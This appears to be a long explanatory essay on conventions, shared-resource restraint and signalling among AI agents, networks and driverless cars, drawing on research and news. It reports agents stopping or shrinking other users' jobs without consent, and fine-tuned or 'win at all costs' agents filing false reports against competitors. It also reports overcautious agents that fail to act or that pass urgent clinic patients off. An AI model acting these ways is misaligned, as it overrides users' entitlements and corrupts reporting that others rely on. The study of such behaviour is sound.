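Suppose agent A invents "mip" and says it to B, and then C invents "dax" and says it to B. B knows both words. If B next says "mip" to A, who already knows it, B forgets "dax". When C later hears "mip", C adds it, and the next successful use of "mip" with C removes "dax" from the population. In a large group, the number of words first grows, then the words spread, and finally one replaces the rest. No agent sees the whole group or tries to create a consensus.

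In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models played a similar game. A typical population had 24 agents, all running the same model. In each encounter, two agents each picked one of ten letters at the same time. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The researchers gave each agent a record of its last five encounters but did not tell it that it belonged to a population. They shuffled the list of letters every time so that agents could not coordinate by picking the first one.

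The experiments used three versions of Meta's Llama and one of Anthropic's Claude, all from 2023 and 2024. Every population reached a consensus by about round 15, except those of the oldest model, Llama 2, which took longer. Populations of 200 agents agreed at about the same speed, and agents that could choose from the whole alphabet also reached a consensus.

Some letters became the convention far more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues limited the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory picked M 50.8% of the time, too close to half to count as a preference, yet all 40 of their populations settled on M. Testing a single agent with no memory would therefore have missed the bias, which came from how agents responded to earlier rounds. After a success, they nearly always repeated the successful letter, and after one failure they nearly always switched to their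 partner's. After two failures, they no longer treated the letters alike. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, the agent went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. M succeeded more often as more agents used it, which magnified the difference.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They started with a population in full agreement and added a few committed agents that always played the other letter. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest. The favoured letter is the one the agents settled on more often in the earlier runs.

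| Model | Population | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure. At the other extreme, 16 of 24 is a majority. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite experiments with people that found a tipping point of about 25%. The figures for Llama 3 come from only three runs, with a shorter memory, but a population that one agent in 48 can convert would be an easy target for an attacker.

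The agents in these populations earned points for matching and could see their recent results. Moltbook, a social network for software agents with about 2.6 million accounts, offers no such reward. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* that the average content of the site's posts soon stabilized but that individual agents hardly adapted to one another. They ignored feedback, reacted little to the agents they talked to and never agreed on which members were influential. What an agent wrote seemed to depend on its model or its initial instructions. Frequent contact is evidently not enough to produce a convention if the agents gain nothing from having one.

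### Conventions inherited from training

An agent can also arrive with a convention, as the models tuned to American and Indian driving rules did in the emergency-vehicle experiment by Hammond and colleagues. For the tuning, another model turned each country's rules into questions and answers, which people then checked. Every run placed two cars on a two-lane road with an ambulance coming up from behind, and it counted as a failure if the cars' moves conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

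The sample of 40 runs for each pair is small, but the gap between the tuned models and the general-purpose ones is too wide to be chance. Allowing for sampling error, the failure rates are roughly 1% to 17% for the general models and 62% to 88% for the tuned ones. The test's lack of realism is a bigger weakness. The models were already old in 2025, and they worked from written descriptions of simulated scenes. They chose from moves such as changing lane or keeping speed, and could not see the other car begin to move and then adjust.

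More recent studies test how well models coordinate without having prepared together, which researchers call *zero-shot coordination*. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used nine small games. In one of them, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. The players can also opt out for a point or less.

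If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability p, signalling and guessing earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. Removing the wall earns a certain 5, so the light is better only when p is above 75%. Two randomly selected players from Schelling's heads-or-tails game would match 74.9% of the time, just below that threshold.

Language models did much worse than they would have by removing the wall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched the light on for a cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob in one game, took the light to mean a dog, reasoning that a light is an active warning. Each model justified its own choice as the natural one. Models that wrote programs to play the game often ordered the animals and the light settings and paired them by position. Many put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so that on means cat, although "off" comes first in the alphabet. Others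 treated off and on as 0 and 1, which makes off mean cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Human associations can therefore give agents too many focal points. In another of the games, both players could have coordinated on the lever that paid slightly more than the rest, 1.01, or on the one with a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six of its runs.

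Hayler and colleagues then gave the agents a short, shared written principle to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. This reduced failures in six of the nine games for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. In the cat-and-dog game, agents now removed the wall. The principle is a kind of social law, but it is much more general than a rule about which side to keep to, so developers could agree on it without knowing where their agents would meet. However, it made the agents too cautious in games where they had time to build a convention during play, because they kept taking the safe option instead.

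Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, revisited the question with newer models and got a much better result. Each model had up to two hours to write a program for a cooperative game, test it with a copy of itself and revise it. The researchers then paired programs from separate sessions. One kitchen layout in the game Overcooked V2 requires partners to work out a convention during play. On that layout, programs trained by standard self-play, in which a program learns by playing with copies of itself, scored 145 with a familiar partner and −81 with a separately trained one. Programs written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172 in the same two tests. Programs by different companies' models also worked together, though some pairings lost points, and weaker models did less well.

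Better models don't explain all of the improvement, because the models in the earlier study had to write their programs in one go. Revising the program appears to be essential. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the best possible score with a copy of the same program, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with familiar partners and with strangers. A capable model can evidently write for strangers or develop a private code, depending on what its developer asks for. The tuned drivers in the ambulance experiment had no instructions to allow for a driver from abroad.

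Programs also coordinated better when their model was given the conventions in writing. In Hanabi, a card game in which players give each other limited hints, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players. With a plain-language description of those conventions, they averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. All these games are simulations in which the partners have exactly the same goal. In a broader test of teamwork, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), all six mixed-model teams coordinated worse than single-model teams, though by an average of only 3.3 percentage points, and the mixed teams usually did better on the basic tasks.

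### Why talking does not always settle it

Agents that have time to exchange messages, as two assistants arranging a meeting usually do, may need none of this, because one can propose a rule and the other can accept it. They do need a common language, which is itself a convention. Lewis was particularly interested in language because people could not have created the first one by discussing it. Today's agents, however, already share human languages and technical protocols.

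Agents still have to notice that there is something to discuss. An AI driver trained to pull right for an ambulance has no reason to ask which side the other car will choose unless it knows that some drivers pull left. Even an agent that notices may not act on it. In the cat-and-dog game, the players could not talk, but Alice could remove all doubt by paying to take down the wall. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light was better, but used the light anyway.

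Time is the other constraint. If two cars drive toward each other, each at 50 km/h, the distance between them shrinks by about 28 metres a second. If they are 100 metres apart, they have 3.6 seconds to exchange messages and brake. A proposal and a reply that take a second each would use up more than half of that.

The agent that receives a message must also know how to respond to it. *LANTERN* (2026) tests this with a driving model that gets written warnings of hazards it cannot yet see, such as a pedestrian about to step out from behind an obstacle. Without special training, the warnings raised the model's overall score from 32.2 to 43.1. After the model was trained to respond to them, the warnings raised its score from 34.6 to 75.5. This is still easier than resolving a dispute over priority, because the driver receives a fact and has nothing to negotiate.

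## Restraint in the use of a shared resource

People keep to a convention such as driving on the left because breaking it would hurt them, but each user of a fishery, a network link or a computing budget can gain by overusing it. Suppose ten boats fish one lake, and each extra tonne caught today cuts future catches by two tonnes, spread evenly over the boats. A boat that takes an extra tonne gains 1 tonne now and loses 0.2 tonnes later. The other nine lose 1.8 tonnes between them, so the group ends up a tonne worse off. Every boat has the same reason to take more.

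Restraint in using a shared resource requires a norm and a way to enforce it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described villages that had maintained pastures and irrigation systems for generations. The users monitored each other, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. A small first fine works partly because the neighbours hear about it and the offender cares what they think. Programs lack that concern, so they need some other reason to hold back.

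### How internet senders learned to slow down

Computers on the internet have had this problem since the 1980s. Senders split data into packets, and a router queues the packets that arrive faster than the next link can carry them. When the queue is full, the router drops new arrivals, and the senders transmit them again. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Senders that had waited too long for an acknowledgement sent their packets again, and the copies filled the link. Resending was a reasonable way for each computer to replace its own missing packets, but it made the congestion worse when many did it at once.

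Van Jacobson described a remedy for network congestion in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). A sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion. As long as no packets are lost, it increases the amount of data it has in transit by about one packet per round trip. When it detects a loss, it halves that amount.

This rule also evens out the shares. Suppose two flows start at 10 and 80 on a link that can carry 100. Each adds 5 per step, and both halve when the total exceeds 100.

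| | Flow A | Flow B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| First overload | 20 | 90 | 110 | 70 |
| After halving | 10 | 45 | 55 | 35 |
| Second overload | 35 | 70 | 105 | 35 |
| After halving | 17.5 | 35 | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Third overload | 42.5 | 60 | 102.5 | 17.5 |
| After halving | 21.25 | 30 | 51.25 | 8.75 |

Adding 5 to both flows doesn't change the gap between them, and halving both flows halves it. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain proved the general result in 1989. If the flows grew by a percentage instead of a fixed amount, B would stay eight times as large as A. Real flows don't even out this neatly, because they don't always lose packets at the same moment, and a flow with a longer round trip grows more slowly and ends up with less bandwidth.

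The two senders never exchange messages, and neither knows the other exists. But either would gain by cheating. If B never halves its rate, A drops to 10 at the first overload while B stays at 90. One step later the link overloads again, and A falls to 7.5 while B rises to 95.

For a long time, almost nothing penalized senders that didn't slow down when the network was congested. Most did slow down, because a few operating systems came with Jacobson's rule built in and hardly any users changed it. Sally Floyd and Kevin Fall argued in 1999 that this arrangement was too fragile, and that routers should detect and restrict flows that don't slow down. A router can also give each flow its own queue, so that an aggressive sender mostly delays itself. That removes much of the gain from cheating, but as the network engineer Bob Briscoe pointed out in 2007, dividing a link equally among flows doesn't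 divide it equally among people. A user who opens ten connections while a neighbour opens one gets about 91% of the link. Anyone who can run ten agents instead of one has the same advantage.

### When Google changed the rule

In 2016 Google released a different algorithm, BBR, for good technical reasons. The older algorithms slow down only when packets go missing, so they tend to fill the router's queue first, which delays everybody. They also slow down needlessly when a poor wireless connection loses a packet. BBR instead sets its speed from estimates of the slowest link's capacity and the shortest round-trip time. In the first version, packet loss had little effect on that speed.

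BBR's main rival was Cubic, the default in Linux since 2006, which cuts its window by 30% after a loss. Ranysha Ware and colleagues reported in 2019 that a single BBR flow took about 40% of a link's capacity against as many as 16 flows using Cubic or the older Reno. With 16 competitors, an equal share would have been 5.9%, but each competitor got about 3.75%. The cause was BBR's cap on how much data it keeps in transit, which sets its share when it competes with the older algorithms and does not shrink as more competitors arrive.

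Google didn't need anyone's agreement to do this. By 2019, Ayush Mishra and colleagues found BBR or a variant on 22% of the 20,000 most popular websites, and estimated that it carried over 40% of internet traffic. Mishra, Tiu and Leong predicted in 2022 that BBR would not completely replace Cubic, because its advantage shrinks as more flows use it. At some mixture of the two, no sender would gain speed by switching, which would limit the damage but not make the shares equal.

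People pushed for changes to BBR. Researchers published their measurements, and Google's engineers revised the algorithm. Embarrassment can apparently still influence the people or company a machine acts for, provided that outsiders can measure how much the machine takes. Version 2, from 2019, responds to heavy losses, and version 3, from July 2023, corrects faults in version 2. Google was already using version 3 for google.com traffic when it presented the new version. Danesh Zeynali and colleagues tested version 3 in 2024 and found that it still had trouble sharing a link equally with Cubic under a wide range of conditions. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, has since taken up a draft specification.

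### Fisheries run by language models

Language models choose how much of a shared resource to take, so they are closer to Ostrom's villagers than to a congestion algorithm, which is programmed to hold back. The first well-known test of their restraint was GovSim, by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024). In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models soon emptied the lake, and even the best sustained its resources in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody took the same amount.

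Those models are now old, but Chopra (2026) argues in *Intelligence is in the Interaction* that better reasoning would not have been enough. Chopra used Fishbanks, a game in which human teams had been wiping out the fish for more than thirty years. Six identical agents, each trying to maximise its own catch, fished for 35 rounds. In one version, they told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they also sent a conditional statement, for example that they would fish cautiously if the others did too. Software running beside each agent combined its neighbours' statements and adjusted what the agent considered before its next decision, and no central program controlled the fleet.

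Both groups overfished at first, and the stock fell from about 2,500 to under 200. In the group using ordinary messages, it stayed low, at 29. Most of these agents eventually cut back, but at different times, so whenever one held back, another caught the fish it had left. In the group using the conditional statements, the agents cut back at about the same time and the stock recovered to 701. This group also caught more fish, 4,480 compared with 3,454, and made 74% more profit.

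The result makes sense, since a boat that holds back alone gives up fish for a recovery it won't get. But it comes from the team that designed the protocol, and the article gives one outcome for each version, with no range over repeated runs. The recovered stock was little more than a quarter of the original. A conditional statement is also not a promise, so an agent could announce that it will be cautious, wait for the others to cut back, and then fish as before.

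Agents that all make the same choice can also waste a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each had to send a job to one of two places, A or B. A could complete six jobs and B could complete two. A had been out of service, and the agents saw a record showing that it was working again. In one set of 24 runs with Anthropic's Haiku model, all nine chose A every time, so three jobs failed in each run and B went unused. If the other eight choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. But every agent had the same model and the same prompt, so none had a reason to choose differently from the rest. Random choice would have helped: if each agent picked A with a probability of three in four, they would complete about 7.4 jobs on average, of a possible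 eight. Computer networks use random waiting times in a similar way.

### One agent for each user, or one for all

Another way to get restraint is to give everyone's requests to a single agent, which then has no other agent to compete with. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with teams in which each agent served a different user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of tokens, the units of text that language models process. In one scenario in this setting, the researchers wanted 288 million tokens and had 100 million. The other settings were a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and personal assistants arranging group orders and trips. The table gives results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as a percentage of the best achievable outcome.

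| Setting | One agent for all (Opus / Sonnet) | One agent per user, with messages (Opus / Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 |
| Code queue | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 |
| Clinic | 84 / 74 | 71 / 65 |

With personal assistants, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Without messages, teams sharing the token budget reached only 7% with Opus and 2% with Sonnet.

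Greed explains little of this. In the token setting, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The teams that did worse also tended to use tokens on jobs they never finished. No agent was assigned to decide whose work mattered most.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet agents did so 0.59 times and Opus agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Leaving other users' jobs alone seems to have protected unimportant jobs at the expense of important ones here, though it is a reasonable norm. A user whose job is stopped may still object, even if the group did better.

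At the clinic, the agents were too restrained. An urgent patient could be seen in time only if an agent moved somebody's routine appointment and rebooked it. When Sonnet agents missed a deadline, they mostly offered the patient an alternative such as a place on a waiting list or a referral to the emergency department. Opus agents mostly booked a later day. An instruction to every agent not to pass urgent patients off in these ways, along with two other instructions, raised the success rate to 95% for Opus and 92% for Sonnet, above the single agent's results in the table.

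Explicit priorities helped in other settings too. In the token setting, adding a lead agent with orders to put the most valuable work first let teams of four and eight outperform the single agent. In the code queue, Opus agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well as a team with a lead. The personal assistants needed a more mechanical fix. The message with a user's request nearly always went out, but in a third to a half of cases the agent that placed the order had not yet received it. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of Opus's failed cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun unchanged.

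These remedies require someone with the authority to set priorities or block an order. A research group or a clinic has such a person, but two companies whose agents bid for the same warehouse space do not, and neither would let an agent that also serves the other make its decisions.

### Reports and penalties among agents

When nobody is in charge, the agents could police each other. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report one another for breaking written norms in three simulations: a fishery adapted from GovSim, a contest between marketing accounts on social media, and a contest between chatbot services. At first, a single report removed an agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run. Half the agents were well behaved. The others had either been told to win at all costs or been fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, which tends to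 make a model behave badly in unrelated tasks too.

In the marketing and chatbot contests, badly behaved fine-tuned agents filed false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained them to, and well-behaved agents were removed nearly as fast as the rest. In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents mostly reported real offenders, because a fishing agent benefits most from the removal of whoever takes the most fish, while a marketing account benefits from the removal of any competitor. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too.

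Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its whole record, with penalties that rose for repeated false reports. Their best version wrongly removed half as many good agents as the simple rule did and caught the same share of bad ones. The rising penalties resemble those in the villages Ostrom studied, except that these don't depend on shame.

Some of this would be hard to reproduce outside a simulation. A language model decided what counted as a violation, and it agreed with a more expensive judge in 81–89% of cases. An agent's record is also useful only if the agent can't drop it by registering under a new name, so enforcement depends partly on identifying the agent's principal.

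### Two readings of Moltbook

Moltbook gives some idea of what happens without such a system. Its agents share a feed, and every post takes up room that another could have had. On 9 February 2026 they published 356,389 posts in a format for trading cryptocurrency tokens, which made up 96% of the day's posts.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, looked for objections in 160 of the site's communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Of the 886 posts they found discussing the token trade, 305 were complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs". Some complaints came from communities that the token posts had not reached. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, had earlier found that posts containing instructions drew a higher proportion of cautioning replies than other posts. Both teams concluded that the agents were enforcing norms.

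*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments and reached nearly the opposite view. When one agent commented on another, the other commented back in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. Comments received only 1,084 downvotes in total. Posts received more, but their downvotes still amounted to less than 1% of their upvotes, whereas on Reddit downvotes are typically 10–20% of all votes.

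These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Manik and Wang measured what kinds of replies posts received, and one group of posts can receive more warnings than another even when replies are few. Their method was also crude. They counted a post as containing instructions if it had a single word such as "use" or "should", and a reply as enforcement if it had a word such as "risky". Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how often agents responded to each other. Feng and colleagues found both results in one data set, which had hundreds of complaints but a reciprocity rate of 2.9%. The complaints amount to about one for every 2,000 token posts on the site.

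A complaint also has to change behavior to enforce a norm. Li and colleagues found that agents on Moltbook hardly adapt to feedback, which gives little reason to expect complaints to have that effect. Feng and colleagues partly disagree, because they found that popular agents published more after their most upvoted post. But that comparison lacks a control group, and an agent becoming more active for any other reason would show the same pattern. Even if upvotes do encourage agents to post, this doesn't show that disapproval makes them stop.

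Moltbook's operators had more influence than its members. Agents on the site fetch a checklist from its server every 30 minutes and carry out the steps. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instructions, and concluded that agents obey hard limits and ignore soft guidance. In their clearest example, first-day activity fell by 88% after the site introduced a cap on new accounts on 8 February.

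The cap can't explain all of that fall, because it allowed 20 comments on the first day and the average dropped from about 29 to 0.4. Posts hardly changed. The token flood came a day later, and a wave of new accounts that only posted tokens would produce the same figures. An earlier limit on comments had no visible effect. A ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community cut promotional posts by 83%, but other posts fell too, so the promotional share only dropped from 40.5% to 35.7%, and by the end of the month it was above 50%.

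The line between hard limits and soft requests is also not very clear. Posts fell by 48% after a new checklist merely asked agents not to post just because time had passed. Whether an instruction is in the checklist seems to matter more. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect when it appeared elsewhere in the site's files. After it was added to the checklist, the share of comments with an upvote rose, though only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The same checklist made answering replies to one's own posts the top priority, but authors were no more likely to return to their threads over the next four days.

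People may also have written some of the complaints. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz found early on that nobody could tell whether a post came from an agent or from a person posing as one, as Fortune (2026) reported. Moltbook later added a puzzle meant to keep people out, but a person can have an AI system solve it.

Meta agreed to buy the site in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and The Decoder reported that existing customers could keep using it "temporarily". The site was still running ten months after its launch. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, counted 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to the end of July. If their collection is comparable with the earlier one, posting had slowed from over 30,000 a day in the first six weeks to about 13,000.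 Of the millions of registered accounts, only 183,565 had posted or commented. Exchanges were still mostly one-way, more so than on Reddit over a similar six months in 2008, when Reddit's users had only just begun to create their own communities.

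## Signals between machines

An agent gives up nothing by complaining on Moltbook, and other agents lose little by ignoring the complaint. Some signals are harder to dismiss because the sender gives something up or cannot easily go back on them. The table compares four kinds.

| Kind of signal | Example | Why others might believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement that reveals intent | A car slows beside a passing place | A car that means to go first seldom slows there |
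| Free message, or *cheap talk* | A driver flashes the headlights | The sender may have no reason to mislead |
| Costly act | A diner pays £5 to book a table | A bluff would cost more than it gains |
| Binding commitment | A driver throws the steering wheel out of the window | The driver can no longer turn |

A £5 booking fee would deter an assistant that reserves every table in town. A diner who means to come may value the table at £20 and will pay the fee. The assistant might value each spare table at £2, so it will not pay. A costly signal separates honest senders from bluffers only if its cost is more than a bluffer would gain from sending it and less than an honest sender would.

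In an old illustration from the theory of chicken, a driver commits to going straight by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. This works only if the other driver sees it in time, and if both drivers do it, they crash. Software can commit itself by handing the decision to another party, such as the computer that grants reservations at a junction. A company's promise about how its own cars will behave is a weaker commitment, because the company can change their software overnight.

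### When cheap talk is credible

Suppose two delivery robots, A and B, must meet at one of two doors to hand over a parcel. Each gets 1 if they pick the same door and 0 if they don't. If A sends the message "north door", B should go there. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin set out two tests for messages in *Cheap Talk* (1996). A message is *self-committing* if the sender, once believed, wants to do what it announced. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants others to believe it only when it is true. "North door" passes both, because A wants to go north if B will be there, and A would gain nothing by sending B north if it were going south itself.

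On the narrow road, with the values used earlier for a clear run and for pulling over, interests partly conflict. Driver A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B goes straight | B pulls over |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | 0, 0 | 10, 6 |
| **A pulls over** | 6, 10 | 6, 6 |

"I'm going straight" is self-committing, because if B believes it and pulls over, A gets 10 by going straight. But it isn't self-signalling, because even a driver who would eventually give way might send it first in case B pulls over, so B learns nothing from it. "Go ahead" is more credible, since a driver who intended to go straight would risk a crash by sending it. It is less credible with automatic steering, because A then gets 7 by going straight even after telling B to go ahead. This may help explain why messages didn't help the drivers with automatic steering in the robot-car experiment.

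A fishing boat's promise to hold back isn't even self-committing, since the boat still gains by taking more after the others believe it.

### Reading movement instead of faces

Driverless cars can't make eye contact, so they rely mainly on each other's movements. Prediction software uses a nearby vehicle's recent positions and speeds to estimate how likely it is to follow each of several paths. Suppose a robotaxi's software estimates a 50% chance that an oncoming car will give way. If 80% of cars that give way have slowed down by this point, and 20% of the others have, seeing the car slow raises the estimate to 80%.

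Those percentages depend on who is driving. Herger (2026) observes in *First Robotaxi Triell* that robotaxis learned to cope with erratic human drivers and now meet other robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way. If cautious machines slow down 60% of the time even when they intend to go first, the probability that a slowing car will give way rises only to 57%, so the signal loses most of its meaning even though both cars' sensors work perfectly.

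Herger was writing about a video from Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and an Amazon Zoox car block each other on a street lined with parked cars. 快科技's Chinese-language report *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026) says the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way. Two human drivers would probably have taken those movements as an agreement about who should go. The report also says that cars from the three companies cannot communicate with one another, but it quotes none of the companies.

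The horn also works poorly as a signal between driverless cars. In August 2024, Waymo cars returning to a San Francisco car park kept neighbours awake by honking at each other. Waymo had recently set its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed towards them, which is a sensible warning to a human driver who has not looked. In a car park full of Waymos, the honks were redundant because the reversing cars had already detected the other cars with their own sensors.

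### What cars send by radio

Vehicle-to-vehicle radio can carry more information than a horn. The American standard defines a *basic safety message*, which a car broadcasts about ten times a second over a range of roughly a kilometre. Its core part contains the car's position, heading, speed, acceleration, steering-wheel angle and size. A second part holds optional data. A receiving car can therefore track another car behind a lorry or around a corner, but the core part describes only the sender's current state, so the receiving car has to infer whether the sender plans to go first.

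Cars sign these messages digitally. A valid signature shows that a certified device sent the message and that nobody has altered it since, but the position it reports can still be wrong. For that reason, a US proposal to require the radios in new cars (Federal Register, 2017) also covered reporting misbehaving devices. The government withdrew the proposal in 2023.

Newer standards let cars ask for things. The American one dates from March 2023, while the European one was still a draft in January 2025, according to the references in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026). *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026) describes an exchange built on the same principles:

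1. A car that wants to change lane, say, broadcasts a request every 100 milliseconds.
2. The other car accepts with a response, which it also repeats every 100 milliseconds. If it sends some other message instead, or time runs out, the request has failed.
3. The first car confirms, and both carry out the agreed movements until they finish or reach a second time limit.

At that pace the three messages take about 0.3 seconds, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres. The confirmation brings a non-binding message closer to a commitment, but not an absolute one, because either car must still brake if a child runs into the road. The car that accepted the request could also fail to make room because its passenger was in a hurry. The exchange has no penalty for that, so regulators or the other companies would have to impose one.

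Few cars can do any of this. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, an association of car makers and telecommunications companies, says its members are currently working on warnings about hazards, roadworks and emergency vehicles, and treats negotiation between automated cars as a later step. Volkswagen had built 2.3 million vehicles with warning radios by late 2025, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025) from CARIAD, the group's software company. China has the most ambitious government programme, but TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) estimates that only about 4% of the country's vehicles had C-V2X, the cellular version of the technology, in 2025. If cars met at random, both would have it in about one meeting out of 625.

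The radios are not all compatible. Carter (2026) explains in *Volkswagen's Car2X technology connects vehicles for safer driving* that Volkswagen's system uses a form of Wi-Fi. The United States chose C-V2X and set 14 December 2026 as the last day for roadside units that use its older standard. Deployment of that standard had been "extremely sparse" over two decades, according to the FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025). TechInsights (2026) blames conflicting policies in the EU and India for slowing adoption further.

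No rival robotaxi operators are publicly known to exchange messages of either sort. Each would have to fit compatible radios and trust what its competitor's cars sent, and it would gain little until the competitor did the same.

### Cars that negotiate in English

Language models could let cars negotiate without a special message for each manoeuvre. *CoopReflect* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator. Every half-second of simulated time, a language model read a description of what its car could see, then chose a driving command and could send a message in English. The table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destination on time without a collision in three situations where the cars' plans conflicted.

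| Situation | Silent, no practice | With messages, no practice | With messages, after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 7.2% | 11.7% | 95.6% |
| Joining a highway | 0% | 32.8% | 93.3% |
| Leaving a highway | 66.1% | 46.7% | 81.1% |

Talking without practice raised the collision rate for cars leaving the highway from 33.3% to 53.3%. Some messages didn't convey the information the other car needed. Others made sense to a human reader, but the car that received them still drove wrongly.

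When poor cooperation caused a failure, the models held a debriefing in which they took turns reviewing their records and proposing a joint strategy. Each then wrote its own instructions for the next attempt, with up to 60 attempts in each situation. Practice accounts for part of the improvement. When joining the highway, silent cars that reviewed their own mistakes reached 84.4%, compared with 93.3% for the debriefed cars. In the overtaking test, the same silent method reached only 36.7%, so the messages seem to have mattered much more there.

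The original model, GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, needed about 10 seconds for each half-second decision. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful runs, which cut the time to 0.14 to 0.45 seconds. The smaller model succeeded in 89% to 100% of cases in the three negotiations.

The experiment scored these cars as a group, so each car benefited when the others succeeded. Their payoffs were closer to those of robots choosing a door than to those of drivers who each want the other to pull over. Robotaxis from rival companies would have some reason to exaggerate how urgent their trips were, and the experiment did not test whether a car can recognise such exaggeration.

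### The order book as a set of signals

Traders have far more experience with exaggeration. On most exchanges, a trader can offer to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price, and the offers waiting for a match make up the *order book*. A large amount waiting to buy suggests that the price will rise. Trading programs often combine the best buying price, or bid, with the best selling price, or ask, and weight them by quantity:

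estimated price = (bid quantity × ask + ask quantity × bid) ÷ (bid quantity + ask quantity)

If the bid is £10.00 and the ask is £10.02, with 200 shares at each, the estimate is £10.01. If a bid for 1,800 more shares arrives, the estimate rises to about £10.018, and programs that follow it raise their own bids. A trader engaged in *spoofing* places the large bid only to cause that rise, sells to those programs, and then cancels the bid. Spoofers usually place the large order slightly behind the best price, where it is less likely to trade but still visible to programs that process more of the order book.

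An order is a real commitment while it stands, since anyone may trade against it. But if a program can withdraw the order within milliseconds, it commits the program to little more than talk would. Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman studied the consequences in a simulated market in 2017. Traders who learned from the order book did well in markets without spoofing, but a spoofer could push prices in the direction it wanted. When the traders could adapt, fewer of them used the book, and their total gains from trade generally fell. Some still used it in most of the simulated markets, so spoofing continued to work.

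US law has banned spoofing since 2010, and defines it as placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it trades. That intention is hard to prove, because honest dealers also cancel most of their orders as prices move. The first trader convicted under the ban, Michael Coscia, had commissioned programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other, then cancelled the large ones within a fraction of a second. Coscia made about $1.4 million in 2011. The prosecution could call the programmer, who testified that Coscia had asked for the large orders to act as a decoy.

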